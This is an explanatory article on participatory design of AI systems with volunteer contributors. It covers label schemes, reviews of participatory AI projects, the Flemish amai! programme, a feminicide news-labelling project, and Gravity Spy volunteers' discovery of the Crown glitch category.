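# Participatory design of AI systems with volunteer contributors

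## Where volunteers can influence an AI system

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from material that people give away, such as photographs of birds, recordings of speech, or judgements on whether a Wikipedia edit is vandalism. A volunteer contributor is a person who chooses, outside any job, to give data, labels or judgements to a project. Participatory design, a research tradition older than today's AI, gives people affected by a technology a say in its design. In participatory design with volunteer contributors, the people who supply the data also help decide what the system is for, what it learns and who may use it.

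How much volunteers can decide depends on which stage of the project they take part in. In an invented example, biologists have strapped motion-triggered cameras to trees across a nature reserve. The cameras take far more pictures than the staff can look at, so volunteers sort them on a website. The biologists then use the sorted pictures to train a supervised model, a program that learns from examples people have already labeled.

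### The stages of making a model

The first decision is which problem to solve. The biologists want to count deer, but a farmer beside the reserve who sorts pictures may care more about wolves, and a hiker may object to the cameras. At this stage, a contributor could help decide what the model is for, or argue that the reserve needs another ranger instead of a model. Someone who only labels pictures joins later, when the website is already running. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, reviewed 95 participatory AI projects and found several that opened this stage to outsiders. One project gathered stories and counter-stories from Indigenous participants to work out what a system should do.

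The next stage is data collection. Where and when the cameras are used limits what the model can learn. If every picture is from summer, the model has no examples of a mountain hare in its white winter coat. Volunteers who know the area could choose the camera sites or rule out footpaths, while those who only label pictures have no influence over which ones are taken.

The biologists also write a label scheme, the list of permitted labels with their definitions and instructions. A label is the category a person attaches to one item, here "roe deer", "fox" or "nothing there". The scheme determines whether a fawn gets its own label, what a volunteer should do with half a tail at the edge of the frame, and whether "can't tell" is an allowed answer. Writing it is dull work, but it has lasting effects. If the list has no entry for the raccoon dog, a volunteer who recognises one has to click "other",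 and the model can't learn from her identification. A contributor with a say in the scheme could add the entry. Labelling also takes judgement, sometimes a lot of it, but volunteers who only label have to choose from a list someone else wrote.

Several volunteers may look at each picture, and they will sometimes disagree. Aggregation is the rule that turns their labels into one result. If three people click "fox" and two click "jackal", a majority rule records a fox and discards the two jackal labels. Volunteers who only label may never learn how their votes were counted. Contributors could also help decide whether a split vote goes to an expert or stays on record as a split.

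In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Developers choose the type of model, the features of the data it uses and the objective function, which is the formula that scores its errors. They also set thresholds. Suppose the model gives each picture a wolf score between 0 and 1, and farmers get an alert when the score is above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 detects more wolves but also sends more alerts about dogs. People don't need to know how to code to judge that tradeoff, and the farmers can probably judge it better than the developers.

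Volunteers' labels shape the model trained on them, but labelling doesn't let volunteers make decisions about the model, and their influence can be impossible to trace. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes a generative AI project on urban spaces in which community members attended workshops, helped create prompts and labelled outputs on several criteria. The project's documents show how the labels were used in training and testing, but provide no way to trace a specific piece of community feedback to a specific change in the model.

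Developers next test the model on an evaluation set, which consists of labelled items kept apart from training. The choice of test matters because an overall score can hide failures on rare items. If 10 of 1,000 test pictures show a lynx, a model that never answers "lynx" can still be right 99 per cent of the time. Contributors could insist on a separate score for lynxes, or supply hard pictures for the test themselves. Labelling test items does not in itself give volunteers a say in what counts as failure.

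Once the model is deployed, rangers get alerts on their phones, but poachers might also find the animals if the website publishes locations. Contributors could demand a delay in publishing the locations of sensitive species, or a right to switch the system off. Another laboratory can later download the labelled pictures to train a different model, perhaps one that counts hikers. Contributors could set the licence for this reuse or ask for a share of any income. People who only label can stop labelling, but that doesn't withdraw the labels they have already given. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, the urban project's documents mention neither a community right to pause the system nor payment terms that cover new uses of the data.

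Developers routinely return to earlier stages after seeing training results, as *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) points out. This gives volunteers another chance to influence earlier decisions. For example, a bad test result in the sixth month is an opportunity to reopen a label scheme that looked final in the first.

### Volunteers, crowdworkers and users

People who click on "fox" can be in quite different positions. A crowdworker is paid per labeling task, usually through an online marketplace, and may depend on the income. An end user works with the finished system, like a ranger who answers a survey about the alerts. A volunteer labels because she wants to, and can leave without losing anything, though she may be disappointed.

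Definitions of volunteering differ on whether volunteers can be paid. Haklay, Fraisl and colleagues (2021), in *Contours of citizen science*, note that NASA, UNESCO and several other public bodies define volunteering in citizen science (research in which members of the public collect or analyse data) as free choice without monetary compensation, while other writers accept reimbursed expenses or even direct payment. They asked 333 people, mostly practitioners, to rate 50 short case descriptions from "not citizen science" to "citizen science", and the more than 5,100 ratings varied widely. A modest payment for an afternoon's work seems a poor reason to stop calling someone a volunteer. Whether the person depends on the money is a better test, and the cases in later sections include some people who received a modest payment.

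Whether contributors are paid is also a poor guide to their influence, since a paid panel could write the whole label scheme while ten thousand unpaid labellers have no say in it. Crowdsourcing, which collects small contributions from many people, can serve the contributors' own goals. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) cites a worker-led campaign that used it to gather data on how algorithms were setting wages.

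Consulting users gives them less influence than the term suggests. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed 10 in depth, and concluded that companies involve outsiders mainly for commercial reasons. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) treats feedback features as a first step, short of the involvement in decisions that participatory research aims for. It adds that standard feedback forms make input easier to feed into a model but may also make it more uniform. For example, a ranger can use a thumbs-down button to report a false wolf alert, but not to say that she never wanted wolf alerts.

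### From Scandinavian workplaces to citizen science

The demand for more influence over system design came from factories and offices. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions and researchers began joint projects because they feared that computers would replace skilled workers or strip the skill from their jobs. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the principles that followed. The central one was mutual learning, which required designers to study how people worked and workers to learn what the technology could do. The researchers also wanted computers to be tools that skilled workers controlled, whereas the usual view at the time was that workers had to fit into the system. Designers and workers built prototypes together, partly because workers knew things about the job that no written specification contained.

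Participatory design later spread to fields such as urban planning and assistive robotics, and became less political. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) relays a familiar complaint that in public projects, the real design decisions have often been made elsewhere before the participants arrive. Volunteers are more exposed to this than the Scandinavian workers were, because the workers had unions that could bargain. Unless they organise, volunteers who dislike a label scheme can do little more than complain or leave.

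The scale of some AI systems makes participatory design harder. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that any community process can overcome the cost of training a foundation model, the very large, general-purpose model behind a chatbot. They are more hopeful about systems that others adapt from such models for a particular use. Volunteers can influence a wildlife classifier much more easily, because its label scheme may fit on one page and the people who wrote it may reply to volunteers' emails.

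Citizen science has its own scale for how deeply the public takes part. In a contributory project, scientists design the research and volunteers supply or label data. In a collaborative project, volunteers also help with steps such as refining the method or analysing results. In a co-created project, scientists and volunteers design the research together, and at least some volunteers take part in most of it. Haklay and colleagues list a longer version that runs from "consulting" to "collegial".

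The reserve's website, as described so far, is contributory. That is fine, and many volunteers would rather spend an hour looking at foxes than attend meetings. It becomes a problem when a developer calls it participation in design. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes the risk in AI generally that developers collect people's input, combine it statistically and use it to steer a model, so that participants generate data but have no part in design decisions.

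### How far participation goes

The citizen-science scale mostly records which steps volunteers work on, but a volunteer can spend months analysing results without deciding anything. A second scale that records who decides is therefore useful. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides one with four modes, based on nine older traditions of participation, including participatory design and theories of democracy.

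| Mode | What participants do | In the wildlife project |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences, for instance by ranking options | Volunteers rank three species lists that the biologists wrote |
| Include | Deliberate about options that others defined | Volunteers debate the three lists before the biologists choose |
| Collaborate | Help create the candidate designs | Volunteers and biologists draft the lists together |
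| Own | Shape the procedure and decide the outcome | Volunteers settle how to write the list, and approve it |

Delgado and colleagues combine these modes with four questions: why participation is needed, what participants can influence, who is involved, and what form the participation takes. A project can therefore be highly participatory on one question and much less so on another. Volunteers might own the species list but have no say over thresholds. Delgado and colleagues do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project, which seems sensible because few volunteers would want to help set the objective function.

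A review of 80 research papers that reported participatory methods in AI design found that participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80, for example the way a system explains its outputs. In 8, they had input on the model's type, features, objective function or decision thresholds. Only 8 projects involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. In 74 projects, the project leads chose most of the participants. Of the 68 projects that drew out preferences or values through surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 did so only once.

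Interviews with 12 researchers behind papers on participatory AI suggest that short timelines, little money, and managers with their own targets limit participation. One conceded that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token involvement can use people's effort for someone else's goals and crowd out better forms of participation. Presenting a project as participatory when contributors had no real influence is usually called participation-washing.

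These counts have limitations. The paper appeared in the autumn of 2023, so its corpus is at least three years old. The corpus came from a search of computing venues for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design", which favours researchers who work on interfaces. The count of zero for refusing AI was almost inevitable, as Delgado and colleagues observe, because a project that dropped AI would not have entered a collection of AI projects. Most of the 80 did not involve volunteers labelling data.

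### What later reviews found

Later research also found that participants rarely influence models. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory projects and recorded participation in model training in 16 (12 per cent) and in model development in 9 (7 per cent), compared with the 10 per cent that Delgado and colleagues reported for model decisions. The pattern is similar among hospital clinicians, although they are not volunteers. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that clinical staff mainly influenced requirements, the interface and the fit with daily work. In several projects, they also influenced data selection and annotation.

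Newer evidence shows much more participation in choosing the problem. Mushkani found participation at problem formulation in 85 of 131 projects (65 per cent), while in the earlier review by Delgado and colleagues, 10 per cent of cases aimed to let people shape scope and purpose. Lupetti and colleagues placed 18 of 26 justice-focused papers at problem definition, 4 at deployment and monitoring, and 4 across the whole process.

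The difference probably reflects what the reviewers collected rather than three years of progress. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, and excluded those whose only evidence of participation was passive data collection. His map also includes the 95 projects from Magana Arango and Shilton, so the two reviews don't independently confirm each other, and he warns against using the map to estimate how common anything is. Several of the papers that Lupetti and colleagues reviewed are essays that call for participation without involving any participants. A tick beside "problem formulation" means only that people took part at that stage, not necessarily that they decided anything.

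Kim and colleagues looked at a wider range of projects, including crowdsourcing, and their results differed from the earlier ones. In the 37 projects they studied, most participation took place in building datasets and in deployment and monitoring. Researchers mostly recruited either users of the system or "data creators", such as labellers. Kim and colleagues note that crowdsourcing tends to fall under "consult" or "include" on Delgado's scale.

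Sources disagree about when participation happens. Elmqvist and colleagues take Delgado's findings to mean that most of it comes after the core technical decisions, whereas a post by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, places it mainly in the early stages of design, data collection and model development. Both can be partly right, because a workshop held after a system's purpose is fixed but before its launch could be counted as either late or early. But the OECD's inclusion of model development fits badly with Mushkani's 9 projects out of 131.

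The decisions closest to volunteers' work are the label scheme and the aggregation rule. The reviews by Mushkani, by Lupetti and colleagues, and by Magana Arango and Shilton group both under broader stages such as data collection or dataset development, so their counts cannot show how often volunteers get to change the list of labels.

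## Recruiting contributors and running the sessions

How a project runs its sessions affects whether volunteers can change a list of labels. In co-design, contributors and developers make design decisions together, usually over several months of invitations, meetings and revisions. Most of this work is ordinary organising, and contributors can lose their influence at any point.

Suppose the biologists at the reserve want volunteers to help rewrite the species list. They might recruit them through a notice on the labelling website and a letter to the local farmers' association. They then send everyone the draft list and a dozen difficult pictures, and explain how a model uses labels, how long the work will take and whether it is paid. At the workshop, people label the same pictures alone, then compare their answers in small groups. If they disagree about a picture, the cause may be a bad definition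 rather than a careless volunteer.

Between sessions, volunteers try out the revised list at home and note what doesn't fit. The biologists read the workshop transcripts and tag each passage by topic, a method called open coding, to see whether several groups had the same problem. Finally, they report back on which suggestions they adopted, which they turned down, and why, so that the volunteer who asked for a raccoon dog label knows whether the request was considered.

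Some projects recruit contributors and run sessions largely on an existing website. Volunteers on Gravity Spy, who sort noise from gravitational-wave detectors, have proposed new categories during their ordinary labelling. Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Gravity Spy, has used both surveys and workshops.

### How projects find people

Kim and colleagues found that most of their 37 projects (22) recruited through organisations such as charities, universities or online communities. Seventeen advertised, for example on social media, mailing lists or posters. Ten used personal networks and 6 recruited at events. Many combined these methods. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did so in 5. These counts are incomplete because 20 of the 37 projects did not document how they recruited every group involved.

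Published papers rarely describe failed recruitment, so Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers. The obstacles included money and paperwork. A partner organisation needs funds for its staff's time as well as its members' time. One interviewee regretted leaving out a whole group of affected people, but including them could have added years to the study, partly because of ethics approval.

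Approaching strangers often failed. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits and could not set up a single collaboration. Another interviewee said that an unexpected offer of payment can look like market research, and that people may refuse because of what a university has done to their community in the past. All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. This worked better, but one said it meant "talking to the same people with the same interests".

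Even when recruitment succeeded, the system didn't always last. Three of the five said nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them, either because the researchers had moved on or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data.

Five interviews can reveal problems but not how common they are. Kim and colleagues contacted ten researchers they already knew of, and acknowledge that their networks shaped who replied. They interviewed no community groups, so their explanations for why people refuse come from the researchers who were refused.

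### The amai! programme

The organisers of amai!, a programme in Flanders, set out to recruit people with no prior interest in AI. *Co-creating Artificial Intelligence* (Duerinckx, Veeckman et al., 2024) describes its first three yearly rounds, which began in 2021. The Flemish government funds the programme, and two Flemish knowledge centres run it, one for data and society and the other for citizen science.

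The organisers opened each round by asking the public, "How can AI benefit your daily life?" In the first round, when COVID-19 rules forced many activities online, 389 people took part online and 1,000 in person. The second round reached 139 people online and 20,191 in person. In-person numbers rose mostly because the team could now go to places such as science festivals. The third round reached 28,268 people, all in person. Many people feared their ideas would sound silly. The organisers had most success with one-to-one conversations that began with a person's own interests and turned to technology later. The programme collected 988 ideas, about one for every fifty people reached.

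Staff sorted the ideas under climate, mobility, health and work. They then held co-creation sessions in different parts of Flanders, typically five or six per round. Each session included up to 25 citizens, civil society groups, AI professionals and policymakers. Participants wrote a problem as a story, worked out who had it and why, ranked the ideas, listed possible technologies and described the solution they wanted.

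Groups of organisations then competed for grants. Each proposal had to build on at least one public idea, involve citizens in the research, and include one partner who knew AI and another who knew the social problem. The second round, which had no co-creation sessions, drew only nine proposals. The organisers brought the sessions back for the third round, which drew 33, and Duerinckx and colleagues partly attribute the increase to the new format. But the organisers had also raised the maximum grant from €75,000 to €125,000, doubled the length of both the call and the projects, and offered early feedback, so the effect of the sessions can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

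Experts screened the proposals, and the public voted online on those that passed. The rounds attracted 2,955, 2,455 and 8,026 voters. Applicants campaigned through their own networks, which favoured groups with long mailing lists, so the organisers required each voter to choose three proposals.

The third round added a citizen jury, which gave proposals that had lost the public vote another chance. Its fifteen members met on two Saturdays. On the first, they chose their own criteria, questioned the applicants and scored the proposals. On the second, they debated the proposals' strengths and weaknesses and agreed on a ranking. The top-ranked proposal received a grant.

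Fourteen projects won funding over the three rounds. One used drones to map litter and grew out of 16 similar ideas from the public. Others worked on live Dutch subtitles for pupils still learning the language and a way to search a sign language dictionary by video.

The public had real influence over the purpose of these systems. Few of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave participants a say in that decision. People who submitted ideas were, in Delgado's terms, consulted. The jurors had much more power, but over only one of the 14 grants.

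The opening question also assumed that AI would be useful. A parent could suggest a safer route to school, but the call would not fund a crossing guard. In the second round, however, 118 people attended workshops on the conditions under which they would accept AI. The workshops produced a report and a set of cards. During the funded projects, citizens collected and labelled data, helped design activities and gave feedback. Duerinckx and colleagues do not report whether any of this changed a model.

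### Labelling news about feminicide

A smaller project, on news coverage of feminicide (the killing of women because of their gender), gave contributors a say over the labels. Activists who count these killings rely largely on news reports, especially where the state keeps poor records, and many of those reports blame the victim or make excuses for the killer. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe how activists, journalists and researchers built a dataset of articles labelled for harmful and constructive reporting. The team wanted to explore whether software, possibly including AI, could help journalists cover these killings better.

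Five of the six researchers had spent five years working with activists in a network called Data Against Feminicide. They recruited by emailing that network and inviting journalists' groups. For the first workshop, held online in December 2024, 113 people registered and 50 attended. By October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries had taken part in some stage of the project.

The researchers drafted a label scheme from existing reporting guidelines, translated it from English into Spanish and Portuguese, and sent it out in advance as a starting point. The labels included victim blaming and useful information for survivors, such as a hotline number. The workshop began with short talks on how developers build AI systems and what labelling contributes. Participants then split into single-language groups of five to ten, labelled one to three articles individually and discussed their choices. Because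 the articles were distressing, the session ended with a tribute to the victims and a breathing exercise.

After studying the transcripts and written feedback, the researchers revised the scheme and held two more workshops, one in Spanish with 31 people and one in English with 14. They adopted a participant's suggestion that people send in articles from their own regions. They also made the groups smaller, arranged them by geography and asked some participants to lead them.

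Participants prompted these changes:

| What participants pointed out | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs can frame a story in good or bad ways | Trilingual workshop | Researchers extended the labelling to images |
| The passive voice can excuse the perpetrator, a common practice in Spanish-language news | Trilingual workshop | Researchers added it to the scheme |
| Articles can build up the perpetrator's status while degrading the victim | Mexican group, Spanish workshop | Participants negotiated new categories for how articles portray perpetrators |
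| Naming a weapon or a poor neighbourhood can mark a community as violent | Caribbean group, Spanish workshop | Participants widened the "othering" category |
| Too much detail about a killing is a separate fault from sensational language | European group, English workshop | Participants negotiated a separate category |
| Articles dwell on perpetrators and neglect victims | Spanish and English workshops | Participants discussed adding this as a harmful practice |

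The evidence is strongest for images and the passive voice, which the researchers say they added themselves. For the other changes, Gao and colleagues describe what the groups worked out and say they used the discussions to refine the scheme, but they don't show the old and new versions side by side.

Discussion can bring out arguments for changing the list of labels that volunteers' clicks and a majority vote would not record, as it did in the Caribbean group. An article about a killing in a poor settlement mentioned "several machete blows", and one participant had labelled the phrase as sensationalism. Another argued that naming the weapon also cast poor people as violent, because reporters treat guns differently. The first participant agreed and asked for a broader definition of "othering".

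The language groups disagreed on some points. At the first workshop, participants disagreed on whether articles should give the exact location of a crime, partly because countries document crimes differently. Translation also caused trouble when "passionate outburst", an English example of sensational language, became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase that has historically been used to excuse such killings. Later, participants in the English workshop stressed culturally specific terms such as "honor killings" and "dowry death", while those in the Spanish workshop wanted to follow the legal definitions used in Latin America.

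The researchers gave up on a single scheme for all languages and aimed instead for what they call "tactical consensus", a practical agreement good enough for one context. This worked fairly well for the Spanish speakers, who were mostly from Latin America. The English speakers lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and mostly spoke English as a second language, so sharing a language gave them much less common ground. Portuguese speakers had made up 8 per cent of the first workshop, but when the paper appeared the researchers were still considering whether they had the capacity to run a follow-up for them.

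Twenty-eight people went on to label articles at home for pay. Each labelled between 1 and 60 articles, 15.5 on average, for a total of about 430 sets of labels. They could discuss difficult cases in a group chat and on a weekly video call. When they noticed that the dataset had few examples of good reporting, they looked for more. Two of them later proposed a study of the disagreements in the labels.

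Gao and colleagues were testing technical approaches with the dataset but do not report training a model on these labels. The project is good evidence that contributors can change a label scheme and the choice of articles, but it can't show whether their changes would improve a model. Some participants doubted that a tool was a good idea. They worried that AI would make stories more uniform or introduce false information, and one hoped that the process would teach people enough to make the system unnecessary.

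### Who turns up

Both projects let people decide whether to join. This causes self-selection, in which the people who take part differ from those who don't in ways that can affect the result.

A bigger turnout doesn't correct bias in who attends if the same kinds of people keep turning up. If 200 of a town's 1,000 people are enthusiastic about AI, and half of them come to a public meeting along with 5 per cent of everyone else, the meeting will have 100 enthusiasts among 140 people. Enthusiasts would then make up 71 per cent of the meeting, compared with 20 per cent of the town. If a second, identical town joined in, the meeting would double in size and the figure would still be 71 per cent.

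Of the 56 people who applied to join the amai! jury, 68 per cent were over 50 and 61 per cent had a higher education degree. The organisers tried to pick a balanced group and managed it for gender, with seven men and eight women. But they could choose only from the applicants, and the jury still had too few young people and too few people with little schooling. Duerinckx and colleagues think this probably affected the jury's deliberations.

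In the feminicide project, participation fell at every stage, from 113 registrations to 50 people at the first workshop, about 45 at the follow-ups and 28 who labelled at home. Each stage demanded more time and exposure to upsetting material. Participants shared feminist commitments, which Gao and colleagues say reduced friction. Crime reporters who liked their usual way of writing might have produced a different scheme.

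How much self-selection matters depends on what a project claims. If one participant notices that the scheme ignores photographs, her observation holds however she was recruited. But a claim that Latin American women want a particular label would need evidence from women outside the workshop. Gao and colleagues are careful to describe their participants as a "community of practice", meaning people with a shared interest rather than a shared place or identity. Both projects can show that contributors found problems and made choices, but not what a whole population wants.

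### Unpaid labour and shows of consultation

Critics argue that participation can amount to free labour or a show of consultation. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that machine learning already depends on enormous amounts of participation. People improve models when they identify pictures to pass a website's security check or when their phones report traffic speeds, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues want developers to treat this as work by asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering compensation.

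Sloane and colleagues warn that a developer can consult people in a workshop and then carry on as planned. They note that some cities now require participation workshops before approving building projects, and that experts can run these without taking anyone's needs into account. They want developers to design consultation for the particular setting rather than abandon it, and they speak of justice only in connection with long-term partnerships.

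*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives earlier examples of participation that served the people in charge. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made their rule look participatory. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved office workers in design to get better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers benefited. The paper also draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. Birhane and colleagues still want more participation in AI, provided that developers are clear about whom it serves.

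The amai! project is open to criticism over pay. Duerinckx and colleagues mention no payment to citizens, not even to the jurors who spent two Saturdays assessing grant proposals, while the winning consortia received up to €125,000 each. Five unpaid minutes at a festival booth is hardly exploitation, but funders often pay experts to do the work the jurors did.

The feminicide project paid participants for most of their time. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because so many people had registered. After that, participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, or $100 if they led a group. For labelling at home, everyone received $40, and those who labelled at least five articles received a further $50 to $150. The researchers chose a base payment because they did not want to reward volume alone, but this left the most productive people with a low rate. Someone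 who labelled 60 articles could earn at most $190, or about $3 an article, compared with $40 for someone who labelled only one.

Participants had no say in these rates, and they agreed to do home labelling without knowing how much they would be paid for it. The researchers considered consulting them about pay, but decided that this would burden them with a decision they could do little to influence, given the budget and the rules on international payments. Some payments arrived late. Feedback on pay was mostly positive, though Gao and colleagues concede that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

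Contributors also care about credit. Gao and colleagues thanked their participants by name in the paper, and in a survey, participants also said they wanted training, mentoring and public recognition. Projects can easily overlook work that leaves no trace in a dataset. Chang (2026) surveyed 165 ecological citizen science projects in the United Kingdom and interviewed 14 women who volunteer in the field. Many of the women also mentored newcomers, coordinated other volunteers or did outreach, and projects recognised this work unevenly even though they depended on it.

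Both projects did better at sharing power, and neither is a case of participation-washing. Public votes decided which amai! proposals got money, and disagreements among participants in the feminicide project ended the plan for a single label scheme. But the organisers kept a lot of control. In amai!, experts decided which proposals the public could vote on. In the feminicide project, the researchers set the pay, split the workshops by language and turned the discussions into revised schemes. The people who ran each project also wrote the account of it, which could easily leave out contributors who felt ignored.

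Even this much influence may be unusual. Lupetti and colleagues reviewed 26 justice-focused papers and found only four in which researchers and communities worked as equals. They say that in the "majority" of papers the two sides mainly exchanged information, but they list only ten, two of which are also among the four equal partnerships. That leaves two papers that they consistently class as partnerships, one with working-class residents of Detroit and one with a coalition opposing the misuse of smart streetlights in San Diego. Papers seldom explained how participation worked, so Lupetti and colleagues often had to infer it. Their review supports the complaint about power, but it gives no figures on pay and can't test the complaint about labour.

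In San Diego, one of the researchers already sat on the coalition's steering committee, which meant that much of the recruiting had happened before the study began. Lupetti and colleagues see such ties as a source of trust and recommend long-term alliances with community groups. But these ties can also worsen self-selection, because a researcher who recruits from her own coalition will mostly meet people who already agree with it.

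## Changing the label categories

When a label scheme has no entry for the raccoon dog, the model puts the animal in a wrong category, because an image classifier has one output for each category on the list and no others. In many classifiers the last step is softmax, a formula that turns the raw scores for the categories into shares of a whole:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)]

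Here z_c is the raw score for category c, C is the number of categories, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. Suppose the list contains only fox, badger and deer, and a photograph of a raccoon dog gets raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the model gives 84 per cent to fox, 11 per cent to badger and 4 per cent to deer. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding, and the list has no category for raccoon dogs, so the model labels the animal a fox, the category with the largest share.

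The model can give this wrong answer a high probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −5, −7 and −8 would also give fox 84 per cent, even if such low scores mean that the picture barely matches anything on the list. More training on the same list won't help, because training raises the probability of whichever category each example is labelled with. If volunteers have to label raccoon dogs as foxes, the model learns to do the same.

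A catch-all label such as "other" can cover pictures that fit no other category, but the model then has to learn a single category from pictures with little in common, such as a raccoon dog, a hot-air balloon and a person's thumb.

### How Gravity Spy trains its volunteers

Gravity Spy, the Zooniverse project on detector noise, has had to deal with missing categories since it opened in 2016. Its images come from LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time from events such as black hole mergers. LIGO measures minute changes in the length of 4-kilometre arms at its sites in Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington. Passing trains, thunderstorms and faulty equipment also disturb the detectors, causing bursts of noise, known as glitches, that can hide or mimic a real signal. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Gravity Spy*, count more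 than 1.4 million glitches from 2015 to spring 2020, about one per minute of observing. Physicists sort them by type because a large collection of similar glitches makes the cause easier to find.

Volunteers see each glitch as a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and colour for energy. They choose from categories with names like "Koi Fish" and "Whistle", or click "None of the Above". An earlier paper also titled *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of training levels. A model sorts the images first, and beginners get those that it confidently assigns to one of two easily distinguished categories. Experts have already labelled 40 per cent of a beginner's first images, and she learns immediately whether she agreed with them. As she improves, she unlocks more categories and harder images. Volunteers at the top level examine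 glitches that neither the model nor other volunteers could classify.

The levels seem to work. In an experiment in the 2023 paper, volunteers who went through the levels were more accurate and classified more images than those who received all the categories at once.

Advanced volunteers can also use a similarity search. The model reduces each image to a list of numbers that describe its features, and the search returns the images with the closest lists. A volunteer who has found one strange glitch can use the search to collect dozens like it, instead of waiting for them to turn up among tens of thousands of images marked "None of the Above".

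### From sparrows to Crown

In March 2019, a volunteer with the username EcceruElme proposed a category called "sparrows", for bursts about a fifth of a second long that often came in series. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the discussion from forum posts and interviews with nine volunteers. Several people were collecting similar shapes under the hashtags "sparrow", "crown" and "serpent", and they debated which glitches belonged under each. One described a subset with seven glitches in four seconds. Another used LIGO's public logs to trace the history of a "daytime noise" that grew worse when people and trains were moving near the Livingston detector. The category eventually became Crown.

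A proposal must follow a template that includes a name, a typical image, a description and links to a collection of examples. The collection for sparrows had about 75. Volunteers must show that the pattern is distinct from existing categories and common enough to matter. Moderators, some of them experienced volunteers, check that the proposal is complete. LIGO's specialists in detector noise then look for a cause and give their verdict.

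The specialists already knew about this noise. Staff at Livingston had noticed it in the autumn of 2018, and the specialists became aware of it in March 2019, the month of the sparrows proposal. They linked it to ground motion and named it Fast Scattering. Soni and colleagues describe the two discoveries as independent. That seems fair for the shape, which volunteers picked out from the images, but the volunteers who read the logs also drew on the staff's work.

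The old model, which lacked the new category, had misclassified these glitches. Of the Livingston glitches that it classified with more than 90 per cent confidence during the 2019–20 observing run, it assigned 40.3 per cent to Scattered Light, an older category with longer arches, and 12.2 per cent to None of the Above. When Soni and colleagues added the new category and reclassified the data, most of the glitches that moved into it came from those two categories.

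### Comparing the volunteers' and experts' examples

Soni and colleagues trained the same type of model twice, once with the experts' examples of the new noise and once with the volunteers'. In both versions, they renamed the Scattered Light category Slow Scattering and dropped None of the Above. The Livingston percentages below again cover only glitches classified with more than 90 per cent confidence.

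| | Experts' examples | Volunteers' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the new category | Fast Scattering | Crown |
| Training examples of it | 400 | 265 |
| Training examples in all categories | 9,631 | 9,496 |
| Livingston glitches assigned to it | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Livingston glitches assigned to Slow Scattering | 23.2% | 31.5% |
| Validation accuracy | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The experts used information that volunteers didn't have. They picked days when sensors recorded strong ground motion at Livingston. They then randomly selected 400 glitches from those days that the old model had classified as Scattered Light and that had a suitable ratio of frequency to bandwidth. The volunteers' examples came from the collections they had built by eye and with the similarity search.

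Most of the volunteers' training set didn't come from this work. To make the comparison easier, Soni and colleagues added the experts' examples of a second new category, Low-frequency Blip, and the experts' extra examples of an old one, Tomte. The totals in the table differ by 135, which is also the gap between 400 and 265. This suggests that the two sets were otherwise the same. The comparison therefore tests one category, about 3 per cent of the volunteers' set. This makes the test cleaner, but also narrower than the phrase "volunteer model" suggests.

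The expert model classified over 99 per cent of the Crown glitches as Fast Scattering, but the volunteer model classified only about 85 per cent of the Fast Scattering glitches as Crown and put about 14 per cent in Slow Scattering. Soni and colleagues looked at a sample of that 14 per cent and found that the glitches belonged in the new category, so the volunteer model was missing real cases.

The glitches it missed tended to be loud. Of the volunteers' 265 examples, 221 came from a test run just before the main observing run, because images from the test run were uploaded to Zooniverse first. The glitches in those images were quieter. The middle 90 per cent of the volunteers' examples had signal-to-noise ratios between 7.6 and 12.2, compared with 8.6 to 23.1 for the experts'. The volunteers recognised the pattern correctly but collected too narrow a range of examples, largely because of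 the order in which the project uploaded its images.

Two models that share most of their training data can agree and both be wrong, so the railway near Livingston provides a better check. When a train shook the ground on 17 February 2020, the rates of both Crown and Fast Scattering glitches went up.

The validation accuracies look like a win for the experts by 1.3 percentage points, but they are not directly comparable. Soni and colleagues tested each model on an eighth of its own dataset, kept apart from training, so the two models faced different images. An eighth of the volunteers' set would include about 33 Crown glitches among nearly 1,200 images. A model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than 3 points. Most of the 33 would also be quiet, so the test could hardly reveal the problem with loud glitches. (The 2023 paper by Zevin and colleagues gives the experts' figure as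 99.8 per cent, which may be a slip.)

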